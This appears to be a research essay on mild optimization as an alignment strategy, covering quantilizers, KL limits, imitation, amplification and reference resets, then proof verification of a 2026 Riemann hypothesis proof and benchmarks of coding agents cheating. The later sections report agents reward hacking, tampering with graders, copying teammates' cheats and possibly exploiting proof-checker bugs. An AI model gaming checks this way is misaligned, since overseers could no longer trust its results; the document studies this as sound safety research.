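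An outcome can be extremely improbable even though every action that leads to it is ordinary. The proposal relies on this possibility, which the argument from improbable outcomes does not account for.

Suppose a method for making powerful AI safe requires 1,000 separate research results within five years. A hundred people are working on it, and each produces one result a year on average, at random times. They can expect about 500 results by the deadline. Their chance of reaching 1,000 is about 3 × 10⁻⁸⁶, so the good outcome is practically impossible if nothing changes.

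If a quantilizer's base distribution describes how those five years might go for the field as a whole, and the quantilizer ranks the possibilities by the number of results, it would get a little over 610 results at q = 10⁻⁶. That is more than 500 but far short of 1,000, as the argument implies.

A system could instead imitate one researcher's daily work with no optimization (q = 1). If the developer runs 1,000 copies for five years, and they are as productive as the researcher and don't duplicate each other's results, they will produce about 5,000 researcher-years of work. No copy does anything that a human researcher wouldn't do. Only the number of workers has changed, and neither q nor β limits that number.

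Producing many results can still leave gaps, because researchers tend to choose tractable problems, as both Christiano and Yudkowsky complain. Suppose 20 of the required results are on unappealing topics, each of which accounts for only one in 100,000 of the results workers produce when they choose their own topics. The chance that all 20 appear among 5,000 results is below 10⁻²⁶. But a manager could take the very ordinary action of assigning ten workers to each topic, and would probably have all 20 within a year if the problems are no harder than usual.

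Doing more work helps much less if a result depends on an idea that researchers almost never have. Suppose a human-level researcher would think of it once in a trillion years of work. The 1,000 copies do 5,000 years of work in total, so their chance of having the idea is five in a billion. A million copies running at ten times human speed would do 50 million years of work, and their chance would still be only 0.005%. Quantilizing each year's work at q = 0.001 could raise that chance to at most 5%.

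The risks also grow with the amount of work. If a year of ordinary work has a one-in-a-billion chance of causing a catastrophe, 50 million years of it have about a 5% chance even without optimization. At q = 0.001, the bound on the total risk passes 100%, so it provides no guarantee. These figures also leave out harm that arises only when many harmless-looking pieces are combined, as with the trading agent that wrote a program one trade at a time.

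How useful human-level work would be depends on what alignment research lacks. Copies of an ordinary researcher could supply people and organization, but a mildly optimizing agent probably won't find an idea that almost nobody would have.

### Checking the research

Even when the agents can do the work, someone has to tell good results from bad ones. Yudkowsky doubts that people could verify an AI's contributions to alignment research. Christiano thinks this is probably wrong, because checking work is much easier than producing it in nearly every area of research and development.

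A simple model shows how the answer affects mild optimization. Suppose an agent writes n drafts and reviewers choose the one they find best. One draft in 1,000 is a real advance, and one in 10,000 contains a mistake so persuasive that reviewers prefer it even to a real advance.

| Drafts | Reviewers choose a real advance | Reviewers choose a persuasive mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | 57% | 10% |
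| 2,400 | 72% | 21% |
| 100,000 | under 0.01% | over 99.99% |

Moderate selection works quite well here, while heavy selection is disastrous. But if persuasive mistakes are ten times as common as real advances, reviewers choose a real advance at most 3.5% of the time, no matter how many drafts there are. Limiting the search protects reviewers who can check the work fairly well, but it can't make up for those who are usually wrong about the drafts they like best.

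Alignment research is probably hard to check more often than engineering is. When a bridge collapses, everyone can see that its design was bad. Christiano expects that companies will be able to build valuable products without solving alignment, so ordinary failures may not expose a bad solution until it is too late. But he also thinks researchers can learn a lot from toy models of misalignment and from standards that current tools for understanding models don't yet meet. Those parts of the field would be easier to check.

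Jeremy Gillen and Peter Barnett objected in 2024 that useful new science may require dangerous capability. A system that makes discoveries has to overcome unforeseen obstacles, and the same ability could help it overcome people's attempts to control it. Using a human base for a limited agent partly answers this objection, because human scientists also overcome unforeseen obstacles without being a threat to everyone. But this assumes the base thinks and cares about things roughly as people do, which may not be true of a model that has learned to write like scientists.

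Yudkowsky is fairly confident that developers can't get a powerful system by imitating human thought, because so much of it is hidden. In 2022, Christiano found this plausible but far from obvious. He thought progress in language models had shifted the odds to something like 50-50 that imitation would be economically competitive when transformative AI arrives.

### What AI research looks like in 2026

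AI now writes most of the code at the leading laboratories and does a growing share of their research. This fits Christiano's expectation that AI would become useful for research before it became catastrophically dangerous. It is also consistent with Yudkowsky's view that weak systems could do impressive things, but nothing that would stop the next developer from building a dangerous one.

The first premise looks stronger than it did. The rival proofs that VP ≠ VNP came out within hours of each other, and Moonshot's K3.1 Pro trails the best closed models by only months, whereas Yudkowsky had allowed two years for other groups to catch up. But such short leads also make a pivotal act harder to carry out, because the leading developer would have little time to use its advantage before others had similar systems. A world with many developers at about the same level is closer to the one Christiano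 described.

In autumn 2026, AI systems answered mathematical questions that specialists had been unable to answer for decades, without causing a catastrophe. These results also bear on the claim that new science needs dangerous capability. However, computers or experts can check a proof, and success at proofs may not carry over to research with less clear standards. The results are also not evidence that an agent held close to a human-like base could do the same work, since many developers have dropped the KL penalty for reasoning models.

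Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily verified answers and its performance on open-ended ones. One project at the research organization they are starting tests whether agents can carry out open-ended AI research. In the first results, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers that frontier agents produced. If that is still true of the newest models, Leike's plan lacks agents that can do the alignment research it depends on, since that research is largely open-ended. It would also mean that unrestricted optimization hasn't yet produced the ability to do open-ended research that mild optimization lacks.

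Kapoor and colleagues also challenge the second premise. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, which is close to Yudkowsky's first premise, but they don't conclude that somebody must stop everyone else. They favor a broad set of defenses that includes alignment, and they consider society's resilience the most neglected of these. Narayanan and Kapoor laid the groundwork for this view in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), where they compared AI to electricity and the internet. In the new essay, Kapoor and colleagues call AI transformative but expect the pace of its effects to depend more on human and organizational change than on progress in capabilities.

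Their main example is medicine. AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years, so they ask whether drug testing can also become faster. If slow institutions are the bottleneck, limiting optimization delays progress less than it appears to. Suppose an unrestricted agent finds a drug in one month, a mildly optimizing agent takes a year, and the trials take eight years. The limit makes discovery take twelve times as long, but it increases the total time to a treatment by only 11%.

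This reasoning is persuasive for products that must pass through hospitals, courts or government agencies. It is weaker against the danger that concerns Yudkowsky, because a misaligned AI wouldn't have to wait for anyone's approval. In his standard scenario, such an AI emails DNA sequences to companies that make proteins to order, then persuades or bribes someone to mix the products. The delays that protect society from a hasty drug company would not protect it here unless the protein companies screened their orders or other defenses were already in place. This supports the resilience that Kapoor and colleagues recommend, but doesn't show that it would be enough.

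### Observations that would favor each side

One useful experiment would compare two versions of the same model on open-ended alignment research, one held near a human-like base and the other trained without a limit. Experts would review the papers without knowing which version wrote each, and other researchers would later check whether the findings held up. If the limited version did nearly as well, that would support Christiano and Leike's view. If only the unlimited version produced useful work, Yudkowsky's third premise would look much stronger.

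Researchers could measure how hard AI-written research is to check by planting known errors in it and counting how many reviewers find. The most important result would be how that count changes as the agent selects more strongly for persuasive work. Researchers could also test whether doubling the number of copies of a research agent nearly doubles the number of useful results. If output soon levels off, the field probably lacks ideas more than labor, and human-level work at scale will achieve less than hoped.

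The second premise depends on events outside the laboratory. It would become much less plausible if an international agreement stopped a dangerous training run, or if ordinary defenses contained a serious attack by a powerful AI. It would become more plausible if such an attack overwhelmed well-prepared defenses, especially if the AI came from a developer only slightly behind the leaders.

We would learn much less from a few more years without a catastrophe. Yudkowsky expects many of the worst problems to appear only in systems that are already able to kill their operators, so he would also predict a calm period. He guesses that about half of the alignment problems of superintelligence will first appear after AI systems begin deceiving their developers of their own accord. Christiano thinks researchers can study deception in advance by deliberately producing it in weaker systems. His view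 would gain support if a remedy developed on one model kept working unchanged on several much more capable ones, while Yudkowsky's would gain support if each new generation needed a new remedy.

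## Getting further by improving the base distribution

A developer can get more from a mildly optimizing agent without loosening the limit on its optimization, by starting from a base distribution that is more likely to produce good outcomes.

A new base distribution helps only if it raises the probability of success, p, by a larger factor than it raises the probability of catastrophe, c. If it makes the one-in-a-trillion plan a million times likelier and leaves c unchanged, the plan's probability becomes one in a million, and a quantilizer can carry it out fairly safely. If it also makes catastrophe a million times likelier, the developer gains nothing, because any q small enough to ensure success again leaves the risk without a bound.

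### Why copying people isn't enough

The simplest base is a copy of a person. In Arbital's *Against mimicry*, Christiano describes a "copycat" that predicts what its user would do and does it. Such a system wouldn't scheme to take over the world unless its user would. But people and machines have different abilities, and a machine that can't copy a person exactly may copy the wrong part.

Christiano gives the example of a robot that learns from a human how to stack blocks. The human succeeds 95% of the time, in about three seconds, and otherwise knocks the pile over. The robot needs ten seconds to stack the blocks, but it can fail just as the human does. By many measures, the robot imitates the human best by failing every time. A robot that always fails has a KL divergence of 3.0 nats from the human, whereas one that stacks slowly has an infinite divergence, because the human never stacks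 that slowly. A KL limit with this human as the base would therefore allow the robot to fail every time but forbid slow stacking, which is the only way it can succeed.

Arbital's *Mimicry and meeting halfway* proposes that the human adapt to the machine. Each tries to make an evaluator mistake its work for the other's, but the human always completes the task. In the block example, the human would learn to stack slowly. The machine gets no reward for results, so it has no incentive to pursue extreme ones.

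However, the machine learns only what it and the human can both do in ways the evaluator can't tell apart, which may be much less than either can do alone. If the human can only walk and the machine can only crawl, the machine doesn't learn to move at all. Christiano therefore thinks developers would need a further process to build on this shared ability.

### Amplification and distillation

His best-known proposal for such a process is iterated amplification, which Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) tested in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*. In the amplification step, a human expert splits a hard question into easier ones, gives each to a copy of the current model, and combines the answers. In the distillation step, the developer trains the model to produce the combined answer directly. Copies of the improved model then answer the easier questions in the next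 round. To save the expert's time, a second model learns to imitate how the expert splits questions and combines answers. The process needs no reward function, because the expert's choices convey the goal.

The researchers tried this on five toy problems, with a simple program in place of the human expert. One problem was to apply a fixed reordering of 64 items up to 64 times in a row. A team can split 64 applications into two sets of 32 and keep halving the sets, so six levels of splitting are enough.

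The method solved all five problems. It was at worst slightly slower than ordinary training on correct answers, and it used about twice as much computation per question. It needed tens of thousands of examples of how to split questions, whereas ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that the experiments don't show whether people can split up real research problems this way. A critic writing in *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics* doubts that any version of the method would work very well.

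If amplification works, it can raise p far more than c. Consider the 40-step plan from earlier, in which engineers get each step right half the time. Suppose an expert asks ten copies to propose each step and can recognize a good proposal. At least one of the ten is good 99.9% of the time, so the team completes the whole plan about 96% of the time. Choosing among ten proposals makes a dangerous step at most ten times more likely. If catastrophes come from single steps, c rises from one in a billion to at most one in 100 million, while p rises about a trillionfold. A model that learned to imitate this team perfectly would be a much better base than the engineers.

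This calculation has the same weakness as limiting each step of a plan separately. If harm comes from a combination of harmless-looking steps, c can rise far more than tenfold. Each further round of amplification can also add risk, and a distilled model only approximates the team it learned from.

### Resetting the reference model

Developers of language models already improve the base in a simpler way, by periodically making the latest policy the new reference. The best-known example is ProRL, which produced one of the reasoning models that Wu and colleagues tested. *Scaling Up RL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) describes such a run at NVIDIA.

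The researchers trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model that could already reason step by step on 136,000 problems in mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and following instructions. Training took eight consecutive runs and about 16,000 GPU hours, with the weight of the KL penalty, β, set to 0.0001. Over time the penalty began to dominate the training objective, and learning slowed. When scores on validation problems fell or leveled off, the researchers replaced the reference model with a recent copy of the policy and restarted the optimizer. Programming scores dropped sharply when the first run was extended without a reset, and recovered after one.

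Liu and colleagues report average gains over the starting model of 14.7% in mathematics, 13.9% in programming, 25.1% in science and 54.8% on logic puzzles. The logic puzzle figure is partly inflated because the starting model often gave its answers in the wrong format. The researchers also changed the training data, the reward and the allowed answer length between runs, so these gains don't measure the effect of resets alone.

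Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) isolate that effect better in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They trained models to summarize Reddit posts and had a separate reward model compare the results with reference summaries. With resets, a 1-billion-parameter model's win rate rose from 62.2% to 78.1%, but the strongest model's win rate stayed at about 82%. On a second task, resets beat an ordinary KL penalty only for the smallest of three models.

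Several ideal rounds are equivalent to one round with a smaller β, but in the summarization experiments resetting worked better than lowering β. Ackermann and colleagues think this is because each round continued after the reward had stopped rising. The policy then settled where small changes to its parameters hardly affected the reward, and the reward model was more accurate there.

*A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) offers another explanation. Basic reinforcement learning strengthens an answer in proportion to both its current probability and how far it beats the average, so common, fairly good answers can displace a rarer, better one. In one case the paper constructs, the base gives the best answer at least one time in six, yet training makes that answer exponentially rare before it recovers, even as the average reward rises. A penalty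 for moving away from the original base doesn't prevent this, because it must be weak enough to let the policy improve. With resets, the penalty can be strong in every round, and the policy still reaches the best possible reward through a series of small moves.

Resets therefore make strong optimization easier but don't make it safer. Suppose each run is a quantilizer with q = 0.1 that uses the previous run's result as its base. The ratio caps multiply, so after k resets the final cap relative to the first base is (1/q)^(k+1). The table shows the resulting limits for the one-in-a-trillion plan.

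| Resets | Cap relative to the first base | Success at most | Catastrophe at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1 in 100 billion | 1 in 100 million |
| 2 | 1,000 | 1 in a billion | 1 in a million |
| 5 | 1 million | 1 in a million | 0.1% |
| 8 | 1 billion | 0.1% | no limit |
| 11 | 1 trillion | 100% | no limit |

If each model learned its target perfectly and the score never changed, 12 runs at q = 0.1 would produce the same agent as one run at q = 10⁻¹². But each of the 12 runs would need only about ten draws per example kept, while the single run would need about a trillion.

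In the NVIDIA run, the penalty offered no meaningful protection even before the first reset, because with a reward between 0 and 1, a β of 0.0001 caps the ratio at e^10,000. The penalty was meant to keep training stable and the model's answers varied.

A developer can regain some protection by testing each new base. If three million samples are all harmless, the developer can be 95% confident that the base causes a catastrophe less than once in a million tries. The next run at q = 0.1 then has at most a one in 100,000 chance of catastrophe, however many resets came before. This works only if the testers can recognize a catastrophic output and the test resembles real use.

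### Asking a predictive model for better work

Changing the prompt can improve the base distribution without any training. A model that predicts text continues a document as its likely author would, so it can produce better work when the prompt suggests a more capable author. *Conditioning Predictive Models* gives an example with GPT-3.5. Given the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem", the model wrote that no single solution exists. When the title also presented the text as a technical report from ARC, an alignment research organization, the model began a report that claimed to give a full solution. The report was vague and hardly a solution, but the new prompt did get the model to attempt the task.

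As described earlier, when a request is beyond human ability, a successful answer is more likely to have come from an AI, which can raise the probability of catastrophe given success. What counts as beyond human ability changes over time. In 1990, an exceptionally strong game of chess almost certainly came from exceptional human players, but by 2022 it almost certainly came from a computer. Similarly, training on text from after October 2026 would give a model good evidence that a startling new proof came from an AI. That AI might be harmless, but the developer could no longer use human behavior to justify trusting the output.

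The prompt could describe a world with less AI, for example one where a disaster has destroyed the factories that make advanced chips. But a malign superintelligent AI could fake the evidence for that too, so the risk can't fall below the probability the model initially assigns to such an AI existing.

The same problem makes amplification riskier with a predictive model. Suppose the model assigns a one-in-a-million chance that a malign AI already exists and can make any text appear. A project has three stages, each with a one-in-100 chance of turning out as well as the developer asks. If the developer asks about each stage separately, the malign AI is the author of each result about 0.01% of the time, which adds up to a risk of about 0.03% over all three. If each result goes into the next prompt, the chance of all three turning out that well without the malign AI is one in a million, the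 same as the chance that it exists, so it is the author half the time. *Conditioning Predictive Models* therefore favors many separate questions over long chains.

The paper also suggests asking for less. A developer could make increasingly improbable requests and stop when the answers no longer improve, since going further adds risk without adding ability. With careful prompts, this approach might safely produce work as good as the best that any group of humans could do, but no better.

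### What a learned imitator can't rule out

Amplification, resets and prompting all produce a base distribution that a model learned from data. Such a distribution assigns some probability to actions people would never take, and Cohen and colleagues' theorem shows how far an optimizer can exploit that probability.

The theorem applies once something unprecedented happens. For any level of reward below the maximum, some policy earns more than that level while its total KL divergence from the imitator stays below a fixed amount for the rest of the agent's life. That amount depends on how many bits it takes to describe the reward, the new event and the target level of reward, not on how long the agent keeps acting or how carefully the people behaved.

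The proof starts with the imitator's hypotheses about how people behave, each of which is a computer program:

1. Write a program that searches for a policy earning more than the target reward.
2. Give every hypothesis a twin that makes the same predictions until the new event occurs and then switches to that policy. The twin needs only a fixed number of extra bits, n.
3. The imitator favors shorter programs, so it gives each twin at least 2⁻ⁿ times the weight of the original. Past data can't change this ratio, because the two have made identical predictions so far.
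4. After the event, the imitator therefore gives the reward-seeking behavior a probability of at least about 2⁻ⁿ times what the policy gives it. The policy's total divergence is at most n × log 2, or about 0.69 nats per bit.

If the extra instructions took 1,000 bits, the switch would require at most about 690 nats. That is a lot for one answer, but an agent that uses 2 nats on each of 1,000 answers, enough to improve normally distributed scores by up to two standard deviations, uses 2,000 nats in total. A lifetime budget that allows this also allows the switch. Cutting the budget to 500 nats would leave half a nat per answer, which halves the possible improvement, and might still not prevent the switch, because 690 nats is only an upper bound on what the switch requires.

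The theorem treats everything the agent does as one long episode. An assistant that starts each conversation afresh would need the extra divergence again every time, so limiting the divergence in each conversation could give more protection than this example suggests.

Cohen and colleagues' experiment, in which a language model playing a teacher learned to stay silent, shows part of this mechanism in practice. The researchers used Mixtral, an open model, as both the base and the simulated student. They built the KL budget into the policy because they couldn't find a fixed penalty that worked. A weak penalty had little effect once the agent found a rewarding strategy, and a stronger one stopped the agent from learning. They trained three agents with a budget of 20 nats and four with 10, and discarded one of the four because it had learned too little.

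The 20-nat agents also switched from double to single spacing, which fitted more student replies into each conversation and so earned more reward. GPT-3.5-turbo judged the base model's teaching more complex or unpredictable than the 20-nat agents' in 96% of comparisons, and more so than the 10-nat agents' in 71%. A budget of 10 nats lets a policy always do something that the base model does once in about 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one real teacher in 22,000 would repeatedly say nothing to a student. The 10-nat agent was therefore probably more than 10 nats from real teachers, although it was within 10 nats of the base model.

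Silence was both simple and well rewarded in the experiment, but the experiment didn't test the argument's broader claim that the policies with the highest rewards are generally simple.

An imitator may be safe to use unchanged even if it is dangerous to optimize from. Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, reject six arguments that an advanced system trained only to imitate humans would threaten humanity with extinction. A developer who accepts their view could run many copies of such a system at q = 1 and still have good reason not to lower q.

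### Asking for help when unsure

Cohen and colleagues' remedy is a more cautious imitator. It keeps every reasonably plausible hypothesis about the person it imitates and gives each action the lowest probability that any of these hypotheses assigns. These probabilities add up to less than one, and the agent asks for help with the remaining probability.

For example, suppose three hypotheses about an engineer give probabilities of 70%, 60% and 90% that the engineer will repair a power line, and 30%, 40% and 10% that the engineer will shut it down. The cautious imitator repairs the line 60% of the time, shuts it down 10% of the time and asks a human the other 30% of the time.

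If one of the hypotheses is correct, the imitator never makes an action more likely than the real engineer would. Any policy within a given KL budget of the imitator is then also within that budget of the engineer, and anything the engineer would never do has zero probability. Keeping more hypotheses makes the imitator less likely to discard the correct one, but it also leads to more disagreement among them and more requests for help.

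Those requests become rarer over time. An earlier proof shows that if we cube the probability of asking at each step and add the results over all steps, the total is finite. The agent could still keep asking indefinitely. For instance, if the probability fell as one over the square root of the number of steps, the agent would ask about 2,000 times in its first million steps.

Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) prove a related result in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* for an agent that can ask a mentor for help and apply what it learns to similar situations. The number of requests and the total shortfall in reward both grow more slowly than time, even when some mistakes are irreversible.

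The more serious drawback is that the hypotheses' predictions differ most in new situations, where a superhuman agent would be most valuable and a human may not know what to do either. The cautious imitator is also impossible to compute exactly, and nobody has found a practical way to approximate it well. Cohen and colleagues suggest that combining several models may be progress toward a practical approximation, but they hesitate to recommend it where a catastrophe is possible.

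*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (2025) describes a practical way to combine k models. The system picks one model at random and draws an output from it. It accepts the output with a probability equal to the average of the s lowest probabilities that the models assign to that output, divided by the average over all k models. If it rejects R outputs in a row, it gives no answer.

Suppose there are three models and s is 2. If all three give an output the same probability, the system always accepts it. If they give it probabilities of 30%, 10% and 10%, the system accepts it 60% of the time, and if two of them give it zero probability, the system never accepts it. The system is at most R times as likely to produce any output as the safest s models are on average, so R works as a ratio cap, and the developer doesn't need to know which models are safe. But models trained on similar data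 may share the same flaws, and the system would also reject a brilliant idea that only one of the three could produce.

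## Reserving strong optimization for goals that can be checked

A developer who doesn't trust strong optimization in general could still use it on tasks where a verifier can determine whether the agent succeeded. The agent would search as hard as it could on those tasks and stay near its base on all others. If the developer only wants an output that passes the check, the proxy reward is the same as the true reward. Many developers already drop the KL term when they train models on mathematics, as this proposal suggests. Some have also dropped it for agents that use tools, which conflicts with the proposal to keep agents near their base on other tasks.

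Yudkowsky explored an extreme version in a dialogue in which Alice wants to build an AI that only answers questions. She adds restrictions as Bob thinks of ways for it to do harm. She seals it in a chamber on the Moon, tells it nothing about humans and limits it to a few bits per answer. Bob still objects that a hostile AI could choose its answers to steer the future. In Alice's final version, the AI writes proofs of theorems that people picked in advance, using the Zermelo–Fraenkel axioms, a standard foundation for mathematics. The proofs go to a verifier, which outputs a 1 or a 0 before thermite destroys it.

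Bob agrees that this might work, but says it is now useless. Alice suggests asking whether the Riemann hypothesis is provable, and Bob asks how that would save the world. He accepts that some fields of mathematics would be decades ahead if such a machine had always existed. He thinks MIRI's field would be ahead by perhaps a week or a month, because most of its work is thinking up theorems, not proving them.

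### Checking the proof of the Riemann hypothesis

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeta function, which encodes how the prime numbers are distributed. It states that all the function's zeros have real part 1/2, apart from those at the negative even numbers.

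Instead of a paper, Alpöge published 175,187 files of Lean code, about 17 million lines without a single comment. Maier (2026) recounts in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that a prose version drafted with Claude had run past 250,000 pages, and Alpöge wrote that he had not yet mastered large parts of the argument. Hales (2026) explains in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that in a formal proof of this kind, every step is checked down to the foundations of mathematics and the rules of logic. Nobody understood the whole argument, so confidence in it had to come from this checking.

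Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, had explained how to do that eight days earlier, in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, summarizes his four tests. The formal statement has to mean what mathematicians intend, all the code has to compile, it has to prove exactly that statement, and the proof must not exploit a bug in Lean.

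The statement was the easiest part because Mathlib, Lean's community library of mathematics, already contained a definition of the Riemann hypothesis that experts had vetted. In words, the hypothesis is that if zeta is zero at s, and s is neither 1 nor one of −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of s is 1/2. Maier also describes a cross-check in which volunteers combined the new proof with existing Lean code to derive Robin's inequality, a classical statement about sums of divisors that is equivalent to the hypothesis.

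Next, all the code had to compile, since a single broken file could leave a gap in the proof. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that all 175,187 files compiled without errors. Dozens of other people also compiled them and got an identical exported proof.

Code can compile without proving the intended statement. An AI could redefine the zeta function so that the hypothesis becomes trivial, or add an axiom that asserts it. To rule out a changed definition, volunteers wrote a separate file containing only the statement and importing only Mathlib, and two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge's theorem matched it. Sutherland also found that the 8,322 Mathlib files used were byte-for-byte identical to the official ones, and that the proof depended only on Lean's three standard axioms.

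That left the possibility of a bug in Lean's kernel, the small program that checks each logical step. Volunteers therefore ran several kernels written by different people in different programming languages. One of them, nanoda, took 28 minutes on 80 processor threads, and another, con-leche, took just over three minutes on 64. An older copy of con-leche had returned no verdict because it didn't support one kind of definition in the proof. Alpöge's timeline for finding the proof runs from October 6 to November 16, so checking it was thousands of times faster than finding it.

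*Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, appeared on November 21, one day after the release. It declares "full confidence" in the proof and certifies that the proof meets all four of Buzzard's criteria. It also notes that the kernels ran on an inert export, so malicious code in the original files could not affect them.

Within a week, Luke Sernau, colleagues at Anthropic and Claude rewrote the development in about 76,000 lines, less than 0.5% of the original length (Rubinstein, 2026, *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*). Six kernels accepted the shorter version.

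### What the proof changed

Before the Riemann hypothesis was proved, mathematicians had established hundreds of results of the form "if the Riemann hypothesis is true, then ...". Yates (2026) points out in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* that all of these now hold without the "if". Yates doesn't expect the proof to bring any magical new technology or to change many people's lives.

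Cryptography was the obvious place to look for practical effects, because common encryption methods use large primes. Sophie Schmieg's short answer, in Key Material's *The Riemann hypothesis and cryptography* (2026), is that the proof means "nothing at all" for the field. Cryptographers do rely on knowing how common primes are, which tells them how many random numbers to try before they find one, but mathematicians proved that in 1896.

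So Bob was right about this theorem, and Alice's machine would have delivered even less than Alpöge did. If mathematicians were already 99% sure that the hypothesis was true, a verdict of "provable" would only have removed the last 1% of doubt. They care much more about the ideas in the proof, which the thermite would have destroyed. Even with the full code, extracting the ideas is slow. Rubinstein's 265-page working guide to the argument, written with the help of three AI systems, still rests on thirteen hypotheses that it doesn't prove.

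A yes-or-no answer alone is more useful when experts are wrong. Many were wrong about matrix multiplication, and such an answer from a trustworthy machine would have corrected them. But it is hard to name a theorem whose truth value alone would stop a rival laboratory from building a catastrophic AI.

### How often a verifier can afford to be wrong

Few tasks come with a verifier as good as a proof checker. The table compares four kinds by what they leave open.

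| Verifier | What a pass establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Proof checker | The formal statement follows from the axioms | Whether the statement means what people intended; bugs in the checker |
| Test suite | The program gave the expected results on the cases tried | Every other input; programs written only to pass the tests |
| Simulator | The plan works in the model | Whatever the model omits or gets wrong |
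| Learned judge | The output resembles work that people approved of | Outputs unlike the judge's training examples; persuasive mistakes |

How much this matters depends on how rare success is. Suppose an agent draws outputs from its base until the verifier passes one. If the base produces a correct output with probability p, and a wrong output that passes with probability f, then the chance that the accepted output is correct is

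p / (p + f).

Take a test suite good enough that f is one in a million. If the base succeeds one time in ten, 99.999% of accepted outputs are correct. If the base succeeds once in a million tries, half of them are. For the one-in-a-trillion plan, only about one accepted output in a million is correct. A verifier that works perfectly well for routine tasks can therefore be worthless for discoveries, and strong optimization is of most use for discoveries. (This assumes the verifier never rejects correct work. If it does, the figures get worse.)

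Proof checkers come closest to an f of zero, but even they have failed. On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about whole numbers. Lean's kernel accepted it, and so did a week-old copy of nanoda, another proof checker. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) traces this to two unrelated bugs. The kernel skipped a check on one part of certain definitions. Nanoda did check that part, but its own bug made it accept the expression placed there. The current version of nanoda would have rejected the proof. Kumar thought it was a coincidence that the proof got past both checkers, but he couldn't rule out that the model had seen the report of nanoda's bug.

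In September the security firm Trail of Bits showed how a bug outside the kernel could have a similar effect. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (Ilunga, 2026) presents a nonsensical proof of a few lines that Lean marked as correct because of a fault in how it split strings of text. The fault affected every stable version up to 4.33.1, the version Sutherland used to compile the Riemann proof. This illustrates why the volunteers didn't stop at compiling it.

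Lean's developers responded by building checkers that come with their own proofs. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes con-leche, a checker that Claude wrote and proved consistent under heavy human supervision. The proof shows that everything con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, so it can't accept a contradiction unless set theory contains one. This is somewhat circular, because the official Lean kernel checked con-leche's proof. The compiler that turns con-leche into a working program could also have bugs, so the team made a second version, con-ron, in the programming language Rust. An error would now have to get past several quite different programs.

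The worry behind this work was that an AI asked for a hard proof might look for a kernel bug instead. Breitner (2026) says in *Riemann con leche* that he has not yet seen an agent try this unless someone asked it to. Agents very often do the equivalent with test suites, looking for ways to pass the tests without solving the task.

### Tests that pass bad work and reject good work

Several benchmarks measure how often coding agents cheat. Their results range from 0% to over half, largely because they offer different temptations.

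- Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, gave 13 models multi-step tasks with natural shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step or tampering with the code that does the grading. Rates ran from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. Simple changes to make the environment harder to exploit removed 87.7% of the cheating without reducing success on the tasks.
- *BAITBENCH* (2026) planted optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks. Seven frontier agents took them in 57.1% of runs, often while recognizing that the result was invalid. Prompts that stressed validity lowered the rate by only 6.2 percentage points.
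- *ImpossibleBench* (2025) altered coding tasks so that no honest solution could pass. Frontier models frequently cheated, and stronger models generally cheated more.

The formula above suggests one reason hard tasks are worse. As honest success becomes rarer, a larger share of the outputs that pass must be false, and on an impossible task all of them are. Thaman found that models that almost never cheated on standard tasks did cheat on harder variants. *EvilGenie* (2025), another coding benchmark, found less cheating among models that solved more problems, but couldn't rule out that the cheating had moved to harder tasks. A low cheating rate on everyday work is therefore weak evidence about how a model will behave when someone asks it for a breakthrough.

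Cheating also depends on what other agents are doing. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments in which 20,111 agents were given programming problems with one faulty test that only forbidden code could pass. An honest agent could report the test or submit correct code that failed it. Of agents working alone, 7% cheated. When the instructions also said that code passing the visible tests is accepted, 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated. In teams whose instructions omitted that sentence, 4 of 68 agents cheated while the shared record of work was still empty. Of the agents who saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated too.

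The models differed sharply. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. But Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did, so the ranking may depend on the setting.

Tests can also reject correct solutions. SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems, was for a time the standard measure of coding ability. In February 2026 OpenAI examined 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), 59.4% of them had material flaws. These roughly 82 problems make up 16% of the full set, and the unaudited problems may have flaws too. Some tests required a particular function name that the instructions never mentioned. Others checked for features that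 nobody had requested.

A test that rejects correct work does harm when it is used as a training reward, because a model can then get more reward by guessing the test than by fixing the software. OpenAI found that every frontier model it tried could reproduce some of the original fixes or problem descriptions from memory. In one case, GPT-5.2 recalled in its reasoning the release that introduced a required but unstated parameter.

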